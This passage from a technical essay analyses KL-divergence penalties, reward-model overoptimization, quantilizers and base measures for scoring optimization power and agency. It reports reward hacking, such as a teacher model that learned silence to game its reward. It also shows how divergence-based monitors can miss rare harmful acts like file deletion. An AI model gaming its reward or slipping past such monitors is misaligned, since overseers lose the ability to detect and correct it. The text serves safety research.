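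If rewards follow a normal distribution, the best of $n$ draws lies about $\sqrt{2\ln n}$ standard deviations above the mean, and the divergence is close to $\ln n$, so the gain in reward is roughly the square root of twice the divergence. For $n=1000$, the divergence is 5.9 nats and the best draw averages 3.24 standard deviations above the mean. The most any policy could gain with that divergence is 3.44.

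But each curve applies to only one method. Reinforcement learning needed a much larger divergence than best-of-$n$ for the same gain, and Gao and colleagues warn against using KL divergence to compare how much different methods optimize. Some changes to a model raise the divergence without affecting either reward, while a tiny, well-chosen change can greatly alter its behaviour. Gao and colleagues also found that the KL penalty worked much like stopping the training early. It changed how far the model moved but not the gold score at a given divergence, though they suspected this result was sensitive to their settings.

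Later work has extended the curves and found cases where the distance alone is a poor guide. The reinforcement-learning curve also fits methods that train directly on preferences without a reward model, according to *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024), which used GPT-4's judgements in place of the gold score. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, add the amount of preference data. In their model, rewards are normal with standard deviation $\sigma$, developers have $M$ comparisons, and a share $p$ of all replies is relevant to any given prompt. A policy with divergence $K$ can then gain at most

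$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \ln(1+2pM)\}}.$$

If $pM$ is 1000, the second term is 7.6 nats. Moving further than that can't raise the limit, because the comparisons don't contain enough information about which replies are good.

Aouad and colleagues tested how the peak gain depends on the data, using a gold model with 70 billion parameters, proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion, and up to 300,000 comparisons. When the preference labels had no noise, the square root of $\ln M$ explained 97% to 99% of the variation. For the smallest proxy, however, plain $\ln M$ fitted almost as well (99.0% against 99.2%), and with noisy labels it fitted slightly better. They selected or reweighted replies from a fixed model, and they leave tests with human preferences and with training the policy to future work.

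No single level of divergence seems to be safe for every model. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) studies training without a penalty tied to a reference model. Divergence grew steadily in the 1-billion and 6.9-billion-parameter models without an immediate collapse, but similar divergences accompanied severe overoptimization in the 2.8-billion-parameter model.

In *Better Call Reward* (2026), a legal reasoning model's accuracy on 84 test questions fell from 50% to 33% early in training, between steps 15 and 45, while the logged KL divergence stayed below 0.01. The test was small, but by the end of training accuracy on a larger set had fallen by 43 percentage points, and the answers had become longer, with more citations and legal jargon. If the logged divergence is an average per token, a 400-token answer at step 45 would have a total divergence of about 3 nats, which no longer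 looks negligible.

### Rare acts and harmless rewording

Suppose a reference model deletes a user's files in one episode in a million, and after further training the model does so in one episode in a hundred, with nothing else changed. The divergence is

$$0.01\log_2\frac{0.01}{0.000001}+0.99\log_2\frac{0.99}{0.999999}\approx 0.12\text{ bits per episode}.$$

Choosing the better of two replies gives a KL divergence of 0.28 bits from the reference model, more than twice that of a system that deletes files in one episode out of 100. If deletion ranked as the system's most preferred outcome, each deletion would score 20 bits of optimization power. The system's KL divergence is much smaller because it averages over all 100 episodes, including the 99 in which the files survive.

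Harmless changes in wording can produce a large divergence. Suppose the reference model chooses at random between two equally good phrasings at each of 100 points in a reply, and the new model always uses the first. The divergence is 100 bits, over 800 times the divergence from the deletions, though no user would notice the change. If the new model makes both changes independently, the total is 100.12 bits. Grouping the episodes by whether the files survive leaves 0.12 bits, and grouping them by the topic of the reply leaves none. The splitting formula from the first section guarantees that grouping removes only divergence within the groups, but it doesn't determine which groups matter.

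Tuned models seem to differ from their pretrained starting points largely in style. *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (2023) introduced a method in which the tuned model writes a reply and the pretrained model is then checked for how highly it ranked each token. *What makes Reasoning Models Different?* (2025) recounts that the two models agreed at most positions and differed mainly on stylistic tokens such as discourse markers. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) compared two Llama models and found that the tokens the pretrained model still favoured more than the tuned one did were mostly formatting and punctuation.

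*The Imitation Game* (2026) found that imitating example solutions shifted more of a model's surface vocabulary than reinforcement learning did. These studies count shifted tokens without measuring their effects, so they are evidence of false alarms but can't rule out that a few of the shifted tokens matter a great deal.

### Rewards with heavy tails

A KL penalty is supposed to outweigh the reward a policy gains by exploiting the reward model. Whether it does depends on how often the reference model already produces text with an extremely high score. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove that if the reference model's rewards are *heavy-tailed*, meaning that the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential, some policies get arbitrarily high average reward with arbitrarily small KL divergence.

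For example, suppose the reward exceeds $t$ with probability $1/t^3$ under the reference model, for $t$ of at least 1. Suppose a new model raises that probability to $10/t$ for one large value of $t$, without changing the relative probabilities of outcomes above $t$ or of those below it. The average reward rises by about 15. The divergence from the reference is 0.22 bits for $t=1000$ and 0.0004 bits for $t=1{,}000{,}000$. If the extreme scores are errors of the reward model, users gain nothing from the increase.

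With light tails, a small divergence allows only a small gain in reward. If the errors are also independent of true quality, weakening the penalty lets true quality rise without limit, provided quality has no upper bound. Kwa and colleagues examined two public reward models and found mostly light tails. For one of them, the result depended on the base measure. Its scores looked roughly normal on text from a Llama chat model, but the evidence was ambiguous on sequences of random tokens.

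They also searched for token sequences with unusually high scores. The best one was so improbable under the chat model that using it in 1% of replies would add 13.35 nats of KL divergence and raise the average reward by only about 0.02. The file deletions added little divergence because a probability of one in a million is not very small on a logarithmic scale, while this sequence had a probability of about $e^{-1340}$.

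Light tails and independent errors together would rule out the falling gold scores that Gao and colleagues saw. Kwa and colleagues therefore suspect that the errors aren't independent and that replies exploiting the reward model also tend to be worse.

### Quantilizers limit the ratio instead

Jessica Taylor, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a different limit on optimization. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) introduces it with an agent that must make money on the stock market and doesn't care whether it causes a crash. A *$q$-quantilizer* ranks actions by expected utility and picks at random from the top fraction $q$ of a base distribution $P$. Every choice therefore has at least $\log_2(1/q)$ bits of optimization power, and the divergence from $P$ is exactly $\log_2(1/q)$.

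No action becomes more than $1/q$ times as likely as it was under $P$. If $c(a)\ge 0$ is the cost of action $a$ and $Q$ is the quantilizer's distribution, then

$$E_Q[c]=\sum_a Q(a)\,c(a)\;\le\;\sum_a\frac{P(a)}{q}\,c(a)=\frac{1}{q}\,E_P[c].$$

The bound holds for any cost, including costs that nobody thought to put into the utility function. With $q=0.1$, if the base deletes files in one episode in a million, the resulting policy deletes them in at most one in 100,000. Its divergence from the base is 3.3 bits, but a policy restricted only to that divergence could delete the files in about 20% of episodes. Best-of-$n$ has a similar safeguard, because it can select a reply only if it appears among the $n$ samples, so no reply becomes more than $n$ times as likely.

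The guarantee is weaker when the base is more likely to cause harm. If the base deletes files in one episode in twenty, a 0.1-quantilizer may do so in up to half of all episodes. The base also depends on how someone lists the actions. With 1000 equally weighted plans, one of them harmful, the bound for $q=0.1$ is 1%. Replacing the harmful plan with 100 slight variants and weighting all the plans equally again raises the bound to 91%.

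Repetition also weakens the guarantee, since six choices with $q=0.1$ can make a particular sequence of actions a million times as likely as under the base. *When to use quantilization* adds the condition that the people whose examples form the base do not often commit the failures they forget to penalize.

### When the reference is an imitation

Developers would like a model to stay close to people they trust, but the penalty keeps it close to a model trained to predict what people write. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) show in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that a model can stay close to such an imitator while moving far from the people it imitates. Suppose the trusted people never delete files, and the imitator gives deletion a probability of one in a million because it can't rule it out. The people's divergence from the imitator is about a millionth of a bit, so the imitator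 predicts them very well. If a new policy deletes files in 1% of episodes, its divergence from the imitator is 0.12 bits, but its divergence from the people is infinite.

Cohen and colleagues' main theorem concerns an ideal imitator that starts from the universal prior described in the section on Legg-Hutter intelligence. When something happens that has never happened in its data, the imitator must allow that people might now behave in a new way, and it gives simple new behaviours the most weight. The behaviour "from now on, maximize the reward" is simple, so it keeps a weight of roughly $2^{-L}$, where $L$ is the number of bits needed to describe the event, the reward and a few other details. A policy that behaves this way therefore diverges from the imitator by only about $L$ bits in total, however long it continues. More data helps only by leaving fewer simple events that haven't happened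 yet, and they prove that this process is extraordinarily slow.

Real language models aren't ideal imitators, so an experiment also tested them. A model played a teacher and got a higher reward the more positive the student's replies were. The pretrained model Mixtral played the student and also served as the reference. When the teacher's divergence from Mixtral was limited to 20 nats over a whole conversation, it learned to say nothing, because an empty reply from the student counted as neutral and earned half the maximum reward. Most of the divergence came from the first few silent turns. After that, Mixtral itself predicted more silence, so staying silent added almost no divergence.

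With a budget of 10 nats, the teacher was less consistently silent but still used most of the budget on silence. A divergence of 10 nats corresponds to a factor of about 22,000, and Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who keeps ignoring a student like this. If they are right, the teacher's behavior was further from that of the people who wrote the training text than from that of the model that imitates them. GPT-3.5, as judge, preferred the untrained teacher to the 10-nat teacher 85% of the time.

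Lengthening the conversation while keeping the same total budget lowers the divergence per token, but it did not make silence less frequent, and with a budget of 20 nats it made silence more frequent. Cohen and colleagues therefore advise developers to monitor the total divergence.

They also describe a reference policy that would avoid the problem. It takes each action with the lowest probability assigned by any still-plausible hypothesis about the trusted people, and uses the remaining probability to ask a human for help. With high probability, every policy within a given divergence of this reference is within the same divergence of the trusted people's policy. No one yet knows how to compute a good approximation for a language model, and the scheme needs people available to answer requests for help.

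### Which reference to use for detection

Someone who monitors a model can measure its divergence from anything that assigns probabilities to the same outputs. The table assumes a new model that deletes files in 1% of episodes, and invents a deletion rate for each of four possible references:

| Reference | Episodes with deletions | Divergence due to deletions |
|---|---|---|
| Previous release | 1 in 100 | 0 bits |
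| Pretrained model | 1 in 1000 | 0.02 bits |
| Careful human staff | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.12 bits |
| Random output | 1 in $2^{1000}$ | 9.9 bits |

The *previous release* probably shares the new model's style, so using it as the reference causes few false alarms over wording, though intended improvements will still add to the divergence. The comparison misses any fault that both models have, and it can also miss gradual change. If the rate of deletions starts at one in a million and doubles with each release, it reaches 0.8% after 13 releases. The largest divergence between consecutive releases is 0.002 bits, and all 13 add up to less than 0.005 bits. Comparing the last release directly with the first gives 0.09 bits, so an old release is worth keeping as a second reference.

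Every assistant looks heavily optimized when compared with the pretrained model, because answering politely, refusing some requests and using bullet points all count as divergence. This comparison can also miss bad behaviour. Because the pretrained model learned from a broad range of text, it imitates swindlers as well as careful staff, and it may already give bad behaviour a substantial probability in the contexts where it matters.

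Human behaviour seems to be the reference closest to what people care about, but a monitor that uses it will flag a model that solves a problem faster than any person could, or in an unfamiliar way, and will miss misconduct that is common among humans. The monitor also needs a probability for every sentence, which has to come from a model of human behaviour, and this brings back the problem that Cohen and colleagues describe.

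Goal-directedness scores use *random output* as the baseline, which gives any coherent text a very high score. Against this baseline, the model in the earlier example that always gives the same 100-token reply has a divergence of 1,561 bits, whether the reply is a recipe or a threat. The 9.9 bits in the table would be hard to notice next to divergences this large.

A change that produces only a small divergence can still be easy to find. If the monitor knows to look for deleted files, 300 episodes have a 95% chance of including at least one deletion, compared with 0.03% for the careful staff. The 0.12 bits are hard to find when the monitor has to look for them among 100 bits of rewording without knowing which outcomes to group together.

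The choice of test prompts is another base measure. A behaviour that appears in one episode in a million will probably be absent from a test of 10,000 episodes, but will appear about a thousand times in a billion episodes. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimate how likely each test prompt is to produce the behaviour, and extrapolate from the prompts most likely to do so. They could predict the emergence of undesirable behaviours across up to a thousand times as many queries as they tested. OpenAI has tried running models on prompts that resemble real use, but according to *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026), this method loses resolution when the behaviour is rare enough.

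Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, consider an automatic check that accepts every correct answer and possibly some wrong ones. Training depends only on which answers the check accepts, so the rewards, the probabilities and the divergence from any reference model have the same distribution whether the accepted answers are all correct or partly wrong. A monitor that uses only this training record therefore can't tell the two cases apart. Staying close to the reference model doesn't rule out wrong answers either, because the reference may already give many that pass the check. Moya and colleagues therefore had some accepted answers audited for correctness. In their experiments, a correction based on the audits reduced the accepted errors and increased the number of correct answers.

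## What the measures share, and whether any base measure is privileged

The eight measures use very different references, from an old language model's probabilities to a guess about what would have happened anyway. Here they are side by side.

| Measure | What the reference weights | What leaves the score alone | Merging or splitting cases | Could data correct the reference? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
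| Optimization power | Outcomes | Any change of utilities that keeps the ranking | No effect among equally good outcomes if their weights add up | Yes, from runs without the system |
| Utility-based scores | Outcomes | A new scale or zero for the utilities (code length fails this) | No effect among equally good outcomes if their weights add up | Yes, from runs without the system |
| Empowerment | Sensor readings, with weights computed from the channel | Renaming or duplicating actions | Merging readings never raises it | Indirectly, by correcting the model of what actions do |
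| POWER | Reward functions | Renaming states, if the reward distribution moves with them | Splitting a final state into parts with independent rewards can raise it | In principle, from the goals that training produces |
| MEG | Actions, all equally likely | A new scale or zero for the utilities | Merging actions can raise or lower it; merging targets never raises it | No, random behaviour is a fixed yardstick |
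| Legg-Hutter intelligence | Environments | Very little; a new reference machine can reverse rankings | Extra programs for the same environment add nothing, because only the shortest counts | Only with a record of the environments agents meet |
| Voting power | Other people's votes | Renaming voters | Merging voters into a bloc can change everyone's power | Yes for real elections, no for judging a rule |
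| Divergence from a reference model | Replies | Relabelling the replies of both models one-to-one | Merging replies never raises it | Data can show whether the model resembles the people it imitates |

The scores share a common form. Someone lists the cases that count as different, puts weights on them, and compares a system with the weighted list:

$$\text{score}=F(\text{system},\ \mathcal{C},\ \mu),$$

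where $\mathcal{C}$ is the list of cases and $\mu$ the weighting. The main differences lie in what $F$ does with the weights.

POWER, Legg-Hutter intelligence and voting power are averages over the reference. If you can't decide between two references, you can mix them, and the mixture's score is the average of the two scores. The hub at the junction has a POWER of 3/4 if each reward is uniform and 6/7 if the square of each reward is uniform, so an even mixture gives 0.80. Optimization power takes a logarithm after adding up the weights, so a mixture's score is generally not the average of the two scores. The small-cube machine scores 1 bit by length and 3 bits by volume. An even mixture gives small cubes a share of 5/16, which is worth 1.7 bits, less than the average of 2.

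Empowerment is a maximum over the possible frequencies of actions, so nobody has to choose those weights and risk getting them wrong. In their theorems about POWER, Turner and colleagues count permutations of a reward distribution instead of relying on a single distribution.

### Symmetry

Statisticians have looked for a rule that would give everyone with the same information the same weights. The physicist E. T. Jaynes thought that symmetry could often provide one. In *The Well-Posed Problem* (1973), he applied this idea to Bertrand's puzzle of finding the probability that a random chord of a circle is longer than a side of the inscribed equilateral triangle. A chord is longer exactly when its midpoint lies within half a radius of the centre. The probability is 1/2 if we spread the midpoint's distance from the centre evenly, 1/4 if we spread midpoints evenly over the circle's area, and 1/3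 if we spread the chord's endpoints evenly around the circumference.

Jaynes noticed what the puzzle leaves out: which way the observer is facing, how large the circle is and exactly where it is. If the puzzle has a single answer, the answer can't depend on any of these. He pictured someone tossing long straws onto a floor with a circle drawn on it, and reasoned as follows:

1. Turning the observer round changes nothing, so the density of midpoints depends only on their distance from the centre.
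2. Some straws also cross a smaller circle with the same centre. Their midpoints must be spread over the small circle just as all the midpoints are spread over the large one. With $R$ for the radius, the probability that a midpoint lies within $r$ of the centre must then be $(r/R)^q$ for some positive $q$.
3. If we shift the circle slightly, the same rain of straws must give the same distribution of chords. This forces $q=1$.

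A long chord has probability $(1/2)^q$, so with $q=1$ the answer is 1/2. The second step rules out 1/3, and the third rules out 1/4, which would need $q=2$.

Jaynes and a colleague, Charles Tyler, then tossed broom straws from a standing position at a five-inch circle. In 128 successful tosses, the chord lengths fitted the prediction very well. Jaynes argues that any other distribution would have to differ from one circle to the next, and a person who can't reliably hit a circle can't produce one pattern on it and another a few inches away. The base measure here describes the thrower's lack of control, and an experiment can test it.

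In *Failure and Uses of Jaynes' Principle of Transformation Groups*, Alon Drory objects that the argument depends on using straws to make the chords. Suppose you throw darts instead, and each dart marks the midpoint of a chord. If the circle shifts, the midpoint stays where it is and the chord changes, so the third step forces $q=2$ and the answer is 1/4. Drory also stood a pointed stick upright on the circumference and let it fall. Of 700 falls, 363 crossed the circle, and 123 of those, or 34%, made a long chord. This fits the answer 1/3, which he also derives from symmetry.

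Symmetry can therefore turn a physical procedure into a distribution, but someone has to specify the procedure. In *Bertrand's Paradox and the Principle of Indifference*, Shackel sees only two ways to resolve the paradox. One is to show that the puzzle is well-posed, as Jaynes tried to do, and the other is to split it into several different questions. Shackel argues that the leading attempt at splitting also fails as a defence of the principle of indifference. In practice, though, splitting looks sensible in light of Drory's experiments, since each way of producing chords has a definite answer.

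Jaynes admitted that he couldn't see how to apply his method to some problems. In one, a mixture of water and wine is at least half wine, and we want the probability that it is at least three-quarters wine. A uniform distribution over the share of wine gives 1/2, while a uniform distribution over the ratio of water to wine gives 1/3. He suspected that the problem leaves so much unspecified that no distribution could satisfy all its symmetries.

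Several results about POWER also rely on symmetry, because they treat all outcomes alike. The process that gives agents their goals corresponds to the tossing of straws in Jaynes's argument. He expected real frequencies to match the symmetric distribution because the tosser lacks skill, but developers who train an agent aim for particular goals, even if they often miss. His argument would support a symmetric distribution only over the features of goals that training doesn't influence at all.

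### Maximum entropy

A second rule is to choose the distribution with the highest entropy among those that fit what you know. If you know only the list of cases, the rule gives them equal weights. If you also know the average of some quantity $f$, it gives case $x$ a weight proportional to $e^{\lambda f(x)}$, where the known average determines $\lambda$. MEG's predictors have this form, with expected utility as $f$.

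Jaynes (1968), in *Prior Probabilities*, defends the maximum-entropy rule by counting sequences. Of all the frequencies that fit the known averages, those with the highest entropy can come about in the most ways. In 1000 trials, frequencies whose entropy is 0.1 nats below the maximum can come about in roughly $e^{100}$ times fewer ways. This is a good argument if every sequence deserves the same weight, but the count then depends on how the cases are listed. For example, it changes if we split one case by recording the colour of a lamp whenever that case occurs.

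For a continuous variable, the entropy also depends on the choice of variable. Jaynes's remedy was to bring in an *invariant measure* $m$:

$$H=-\int p(x)\,\ln\frac{p(x)}{m(x)}\,dx.$$

If $m$ has total mass one, $H$ is minus the KL divergence of $p$ from $m$, so changing variables doesn't affect it. With no further information, $H$ reaches its maximum of 0 only when $p=m$, so maximizing $H$ returns the base measure you started with. This method can adjust a base measure to fit known averages, but it can't supply one.

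Jaynes wanted to derive $m$ from symmetry. For example, if you know nothing about the scale of a quantity, changing its units should make no difference. This gives $m(x)\propto 1/x$, which assigns the same weight to every interval from $x$ to $2x$. In the cube factory, a density proportional to $1/\ell$ over side length converts to one proportional to $1/v$ over volume, so starting from length or volume now gives the same answer.

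But the weights near zero add up to infinity, so the answer now depends on the smallest cube the factory makes instead of on the choice between length and volume. If the smallest cube has a side of 0.01 feet, the probability that the next cube has a side of at most half a foot is 85%. If it has a side of 0.1 feet, the probability is 70%.

### Jeffreys and reference priors

The Jeffreys prior, which appeared as a limiting case of empowerment, depends on the design of the experiment as well as on the measuring instrument. For a coin with probability $p$ of heads, the prior density over $p$ is proportional to $1/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$ if the experiment is a fixed number of tosses. If the experimenter instead tosses the same coin until the first head, the density is proportional to $1/(p\sqrt{1-p})$, which puts infinite weight near $p=0$.

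*Reference priors* develop the idea further. Bernardo, in *Reference Analysis*, describes them as the weightings under which the data would most dominate what people already knew about a quantity of interest. They depend on the statistical model and on the quantity chosen. Bernardo proposes them as consensus standards for scientific communication, not as anyone's beliefs.

Harold Jeffreys seems to have moved in a similar direction. According to Kass and Wasserman, in *The Selection of Prior Distributions by Formal Rules*, he stopped believing that such a prior uniquely represents ignorance and came to think that people should choose priors by convention. A convention can be very useful because if everyone reports optimization power against the same reference, the scores can be compared, just as temperatures can when everyone uses Celsius. But a convention gives no reason to think that a system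 with a high score is dangerous.

These rules suit empowerment best, because its definition already includes a sensor, and the reference obtained by calculating capacity is closely related to them. To apply the rules to optimization power, someone would first have to decide who observes the outcome and with what instrument.

### Simplicity and the volume of classical mechanics

Giving simple cases more weight, as a universal prior does, still requires a choice of reference machine, and Leike and Hutter's rigged machines show how much that choice can matter.

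Physics has perhaps the best candidate for a privileged base measure. Classical mechanics describes the state of a system by the positions $q$ and momenta $p$ of its parts. *Phase volume* is the volume of a set of states in these coordinates. By Liouville's theorem, as the states in a set evolve, the set may stretch and twist, but its volume doesn't change.

Phase volume also avoids the problem of the cube factory. If you replace a position $q$ with its cube, $Q=q^3$, the corresponding momentum becomes $P=p/(3q^2)$. The stretching of one coordinate exactly cancels the squeezing of the other, so $dQ\,dP=dq\,dp$, and the volume is the same whether you use $q$ or $q^3$.

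This way of counting has made correct predictions. Jaynes cites James Clerk Maxwell, who calculated the viscosity of gases by deciding which molecular states were equally possible. His prediction of how viscosity depends on density seemed to contradict common sense, but experiments confirmed it. Data later forced a correction, however, even though phase volume was the most natural-looking base measure in physics. Around 1900, J. Willard Gibbs's distribution over phase volume gave the wrong heat capacities and always predicted a higher entropy than was measured in real systems. It did not account for energy coming in discrete levels, which Planck, Einstein, Debye and Bohr established over the following years.

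Phase volume is hard to use for scoring agents because it counts molecular arrangements. When a 250-gram cup of water cools by one degree in a refrigerator, its entropy falls by about $4\times10^{23}$ bits, while the text of a long novel amounts to a few million bits at most. Under a base measure that weights every molecular arrangement by its phase volume, chilling a drink would therefore score far higher than writing a book. A sensible comparison requires someone to specify which molecular arrangements count as the same outcome, and mechanics has no rule for that.

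Phase volume can also give a high score where there is no agent. If 100 gas molecules are all in the left half of a box, the arrangement occupies $2^{-100}$ of the phase volume and scores 100 bits under a preference for having them there. A partition down the middle is enough to keep them there. To avoid this high score, the default must already include the partition.

### The world without the agent, and the world on record

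Using what would happen without the agent as the reference solves this problem, since the partition would have been there anyway. But someone has to decide what "without the agent" means, and Demski's objection that one must first find the agent still applies.

Observed frequencies can settle some arguments that reasoning alone can't, as the election results did for the model of voters as fair coins. But we still have to decide which past cases are relevant. Suppose an unheated room is between 19.5 and 20.5 degrees for an eighth of the year, but for only one five-hundredth of January. A thermostat that keeps the room in that range scores 3 bits if the base measure comes from the whole year and 9 bits if it comes from January.

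Establishing a high score from frequencies alone also takes impractically many runs. If a result never occurs in 1000 runs without the system, we can be 95% confident that its probability is below about 0.3%, so the score is at least 8.4 bits. Establishing a score of 40 bits this way would take more than three trillion runs. High scores therefore nearly always rely on a model that extends the observed frequencies to events nobody has seen, and that model's assumptions become part of the base measure.

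The purpose of the question can further narrow the choice of base measure. Someone deciding whether to buy a tidying robot should compare the room with the robot to the room without it. An engineer testing the robot's navigation would learn more by comparing the robot with one that moves at random. The buyer and the engineer get different scores but don't disagree, because they asked different questions.

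Choosing the base measure to suit the purpose seems to me the most useful of these rules, but also the easiest to abuse. The tidying robot scored 11 bits or 2 bits, depending on whether the default included the helpful housemate, so a seller who chooses the default after the trial can advertise the higher score.

### How much a wrong base measure can matter

Even if no rule picks out a single base measure, people may agree that the plausible ones aren't too far apart. Let $\mu$ and $\nu$ be two base measures with a total of one each, and suppose that they never differ by more than a factor of $c$ on any set $A$:

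$$\frac{\mu(A)}{c}\;\le\;\nu(A)\;\le\;c\,\mu(A).$$

Now let $A$ be the set of outcomes at least as good as the one achieved. Taking minus the base-2 logarithm of each part reverses the inequalities and gives

$$\mathrm{OP}_\mu-\log_2 c\;\le\;\mathrm{OP}_\nu\;\le\;\mathrm{OP}_\mu+\log_2 c.$$

So changing the base measure moves the score by at most $\log_2 c$ bits. With $c=8$, a score of 40 bits under $\mu$ is at least 37 bits under $\nu$, but a score of 2 bits can fall to about 0.14 bits. A 2-bit target has a share of 1/4 under $\mu$, which leaves 3/4 for the other outcomes. Those outcomes must keep at least an eighth of that share under $\nu$, or 3/32, so the target's share can rise as high as 29/32.

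For a finite list of outcomes, comparing the weights one outcome at a time is enough, because if no single weight differs by more than a factor of $c$, no sum of weights does either. The bound can also be used to compare two systems that have different goals. When $c=8$, changing the base measure moves each score by at most 3 bits, so the higher score stays higher if it leads by more than 6 bits.

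An average is not protected in this way. Suppose agents score between 0 and 1 in each environment, and one agent averages 0.9 while another averages 0.5. With $c=8$, changing the base measure can lower the first agent's average to 0.2 and raise the second's above 0.9.

Sometimes no finite $c$ exists. The simplest case is when one measure allows an outcome that the other rules out. For example, a default with no robot rules out any outcome in which the robot is running.

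The cube factory shows that this can also happen when both measures allow the same outcomes. Cubes with a side of at most $s$ feet have a share of $s$ by length and $s^3$ by volume. The ratio of the first share to the second is $1/s^2$, which grows without limit as $s$ shrinks. A machine that makes a cube with a side of a thousandth of a foot scores about 10 bits by length and 30 by volume.

But the proof uses only the sets of outcomes at least as good as some outcome, so a bound can hold for some preferences and fail for others. If the owner wants large cubes, the relevant shares are $1-s$ and $1-s^3$. Their ratio is $1+s+s^2$, which is at most 3, so the two scores differ by at most 1.6 bits.

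Long sequences cause a milder form of the problem, because small differences at each step can compound. Suppose two models of ordinary text never differ by more than a factor of 1.1 in the probability of the next token. Over a 1000-token reply, their probabilities can differ by a factor of up to $1.1^{1000}$, or about 138 bits.

There is also a way to hedge between candidates that are far apart. Take $n$ base measures and mix them in equal parts. The target's share under the mixture is the average of its $n$ shares, so it is at most the largest of them and at least $1/n$ of the largest. In bits,

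$$\min_i \mathrm{OP}_i\;\le\;\mathrm{OP}_{\text{mix}}\;\le\;\min_i \mathrm{OP}_i+\log_2 n.$$

With eight candidates, the mixture's score is within 3 bits of the lowest candidate's score. This bound holds even if no finite $c$ connects the candidates, but the mixture can't help if the right measure isn't among them.

### Is agency relative to a frame?

Base measures are one of several choices behind a score. Someone also has to say where the system ends and which variables describe it. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, argue that any measurement of a system's agency is relative to such choices, which they call a *reference frame*. They start from an account of agency with four conditions, and argue that each depends on a commitment made from outside:

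1. An agent has a boundary. A person using a stick can be counted with or without the stick. For a learning program with a neural network, the boundary could enclose the whole network or only its last few layers.
2. An agent is the source of its own actions. Whether a system passes a causal test for this, such as the one in *Discovering Agents*, depends on which variables the model includes.
3. An agent has a goal. But any behaviour fits some goal. Even a broken thermostat that always sets the temperature to 20 degrees can count as wanting 20 degrees, so we need a principle that separates meaningful goals from empty ones.
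4. An agent adapts its behaviour to what it experiences. A fixed policy responds to its inputs, but it always responds to the same input in the same way. Whether that is adaptation depends on which changes in behaviour we count.

The argument is philosophical, and Abel and colleagues leave a formal proof to later work. The four cases are convincing within their scope. The third applies to MEG when nobody has fixed the target variables.

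Abel and colleagues also call the commitments arbitrary, which is a stronger claim. Several choices can be possible without being equally good. For example, voters can be modelled as fair coins or as having shared swings, but the election results fit one model better. Abel and colleagues seem to leave room for this, since they ask which principles for choosing a frame are defensible and suggest predictive power as one.

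In a footnote to *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency*, Kagan, Earp and colleagues (2025) reject the whole approach, objecting that it makes agency "a property of perspective rather than of the system itself".

A score can depend on the base measure without being a matter of opinion, just as velocity depends on the frame of reference. A passenger who walks forward at 5 km/h in a train going 100 km/h moves at 5 km/h relative to the train and 105 km/h relative to the track, and each answer is fixed once the frame is named. Similarly, the thermostat scores 5.3 bits against equal weights from 0 to 40 degrees and 3 bits against the temperatures the room would have without heating, and both scores are facts about the thermostat and a stated base measure.

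Kagan and colleagues' own proposal also seems to need a frame. They sort systems into three classes:

- Class I systems react to the present input and have no memory.
- Class II systems have memory but process information by a fixed rule.
- Class III systems change the rule itself in response to their own activity.

According to the paper, only Class III systems can be agents, though not all of them are. Thermostats are an awkward case because the paper lists on/off thermostats under Class I but "bang-bang" thermostats, which also just switch on and off, under Class II.

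The line between Class II and Class III is less firm than it looks, too. In their equations, a Class III system applies a rule $\mathcal{T}_t$ to its input at time $t$, and a further rule $\mathcal{G}$ updates it:

$$\mathcal{T}_{t+1}=\mathcal{G}(\mathcal{T}_t,R_t),$$

where $R_t$ is the system's latest output. But $\mathcal{G}$ never changes. If we treat $\mathcal{T}_t$ as part of the system's memory, we have a system with memory and a fixed rule, which is Class II. To detect adaptation in simulated circuits, they also have to choose a time window, and they note that too long a window can smooth the adaptation away. None of this makes the classes useless. It means that they describe a system relative to a division between memory and rule, and to a timescale.

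*A Matter of Time* (2026) looks for agency in how a system organizes and maintains itself. It treats *Markov blankets*, sets of variables that statistically separate a system's inside from its outside, as redescriptions of an organization that is already there. A system with a Markov blanket needn't be alive or an agent. If this approach works, it could give a principled way to locate an organism's boundary, but a score in bits would still need weights on the outcomes.

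The comparison with velocity is also imperfect, because physics has an exact rule for converting velocities between frames, whereas someone who redraws a system's boundary usually has no rule for converting the old score into the new one. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond, 2026) supplies part of what is missing, with a rule that connects a detailed causal model to a coarser one. The rule requires that intervening in the detailed model and then summarizing the result give the same probabilities as making the corresponding intervention in the coarse model.

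They apply it to a learning system with two parts, an *actor* that chooses actions and a *critic* that predicts how much reward those actions will bring. The actor tries to get high predictions and the critic tries to predict accurately, so neither has reward as its goal. They prove that a coarse model with a single reward-maximizing agent is still a valid summary of the system.

Other summaries can predict poorly. Jørgensen and colleagues tried to predict the results of a simulation in which 1000 citizens of five countries voted on pollution levels. They treated each country as one agent. When each country adopted its median vote, their error was 89% smaller than that of a forecast that ignored changes in the citizens' preferences. When a randomly chosen citizen decided for each country, their error was 9% larger than that forecast's. So whether "the country wants less pollution" is a good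 description depends partly on how the country makes its decision, and a simulation can show that it is a bad one.

They also prove a limit on what a change of description can do. Suppose a coarse model groups several parts into one decision, and none of the parts ever changes its policy when the rest of the world changes. Suppose also that the coarse model keeps every distinction in the information the decision uses, and that every intervention in it corresponds to one in the detailed model. Then the grouped decision can't be a non-trivial agent, meaning one whose policy differs from one situation to another. A building full of thermostats with fixed rules doesn't become an agent in this sense when someone describes it as a single climate controller, as long as the description keeps all the temperature readings.
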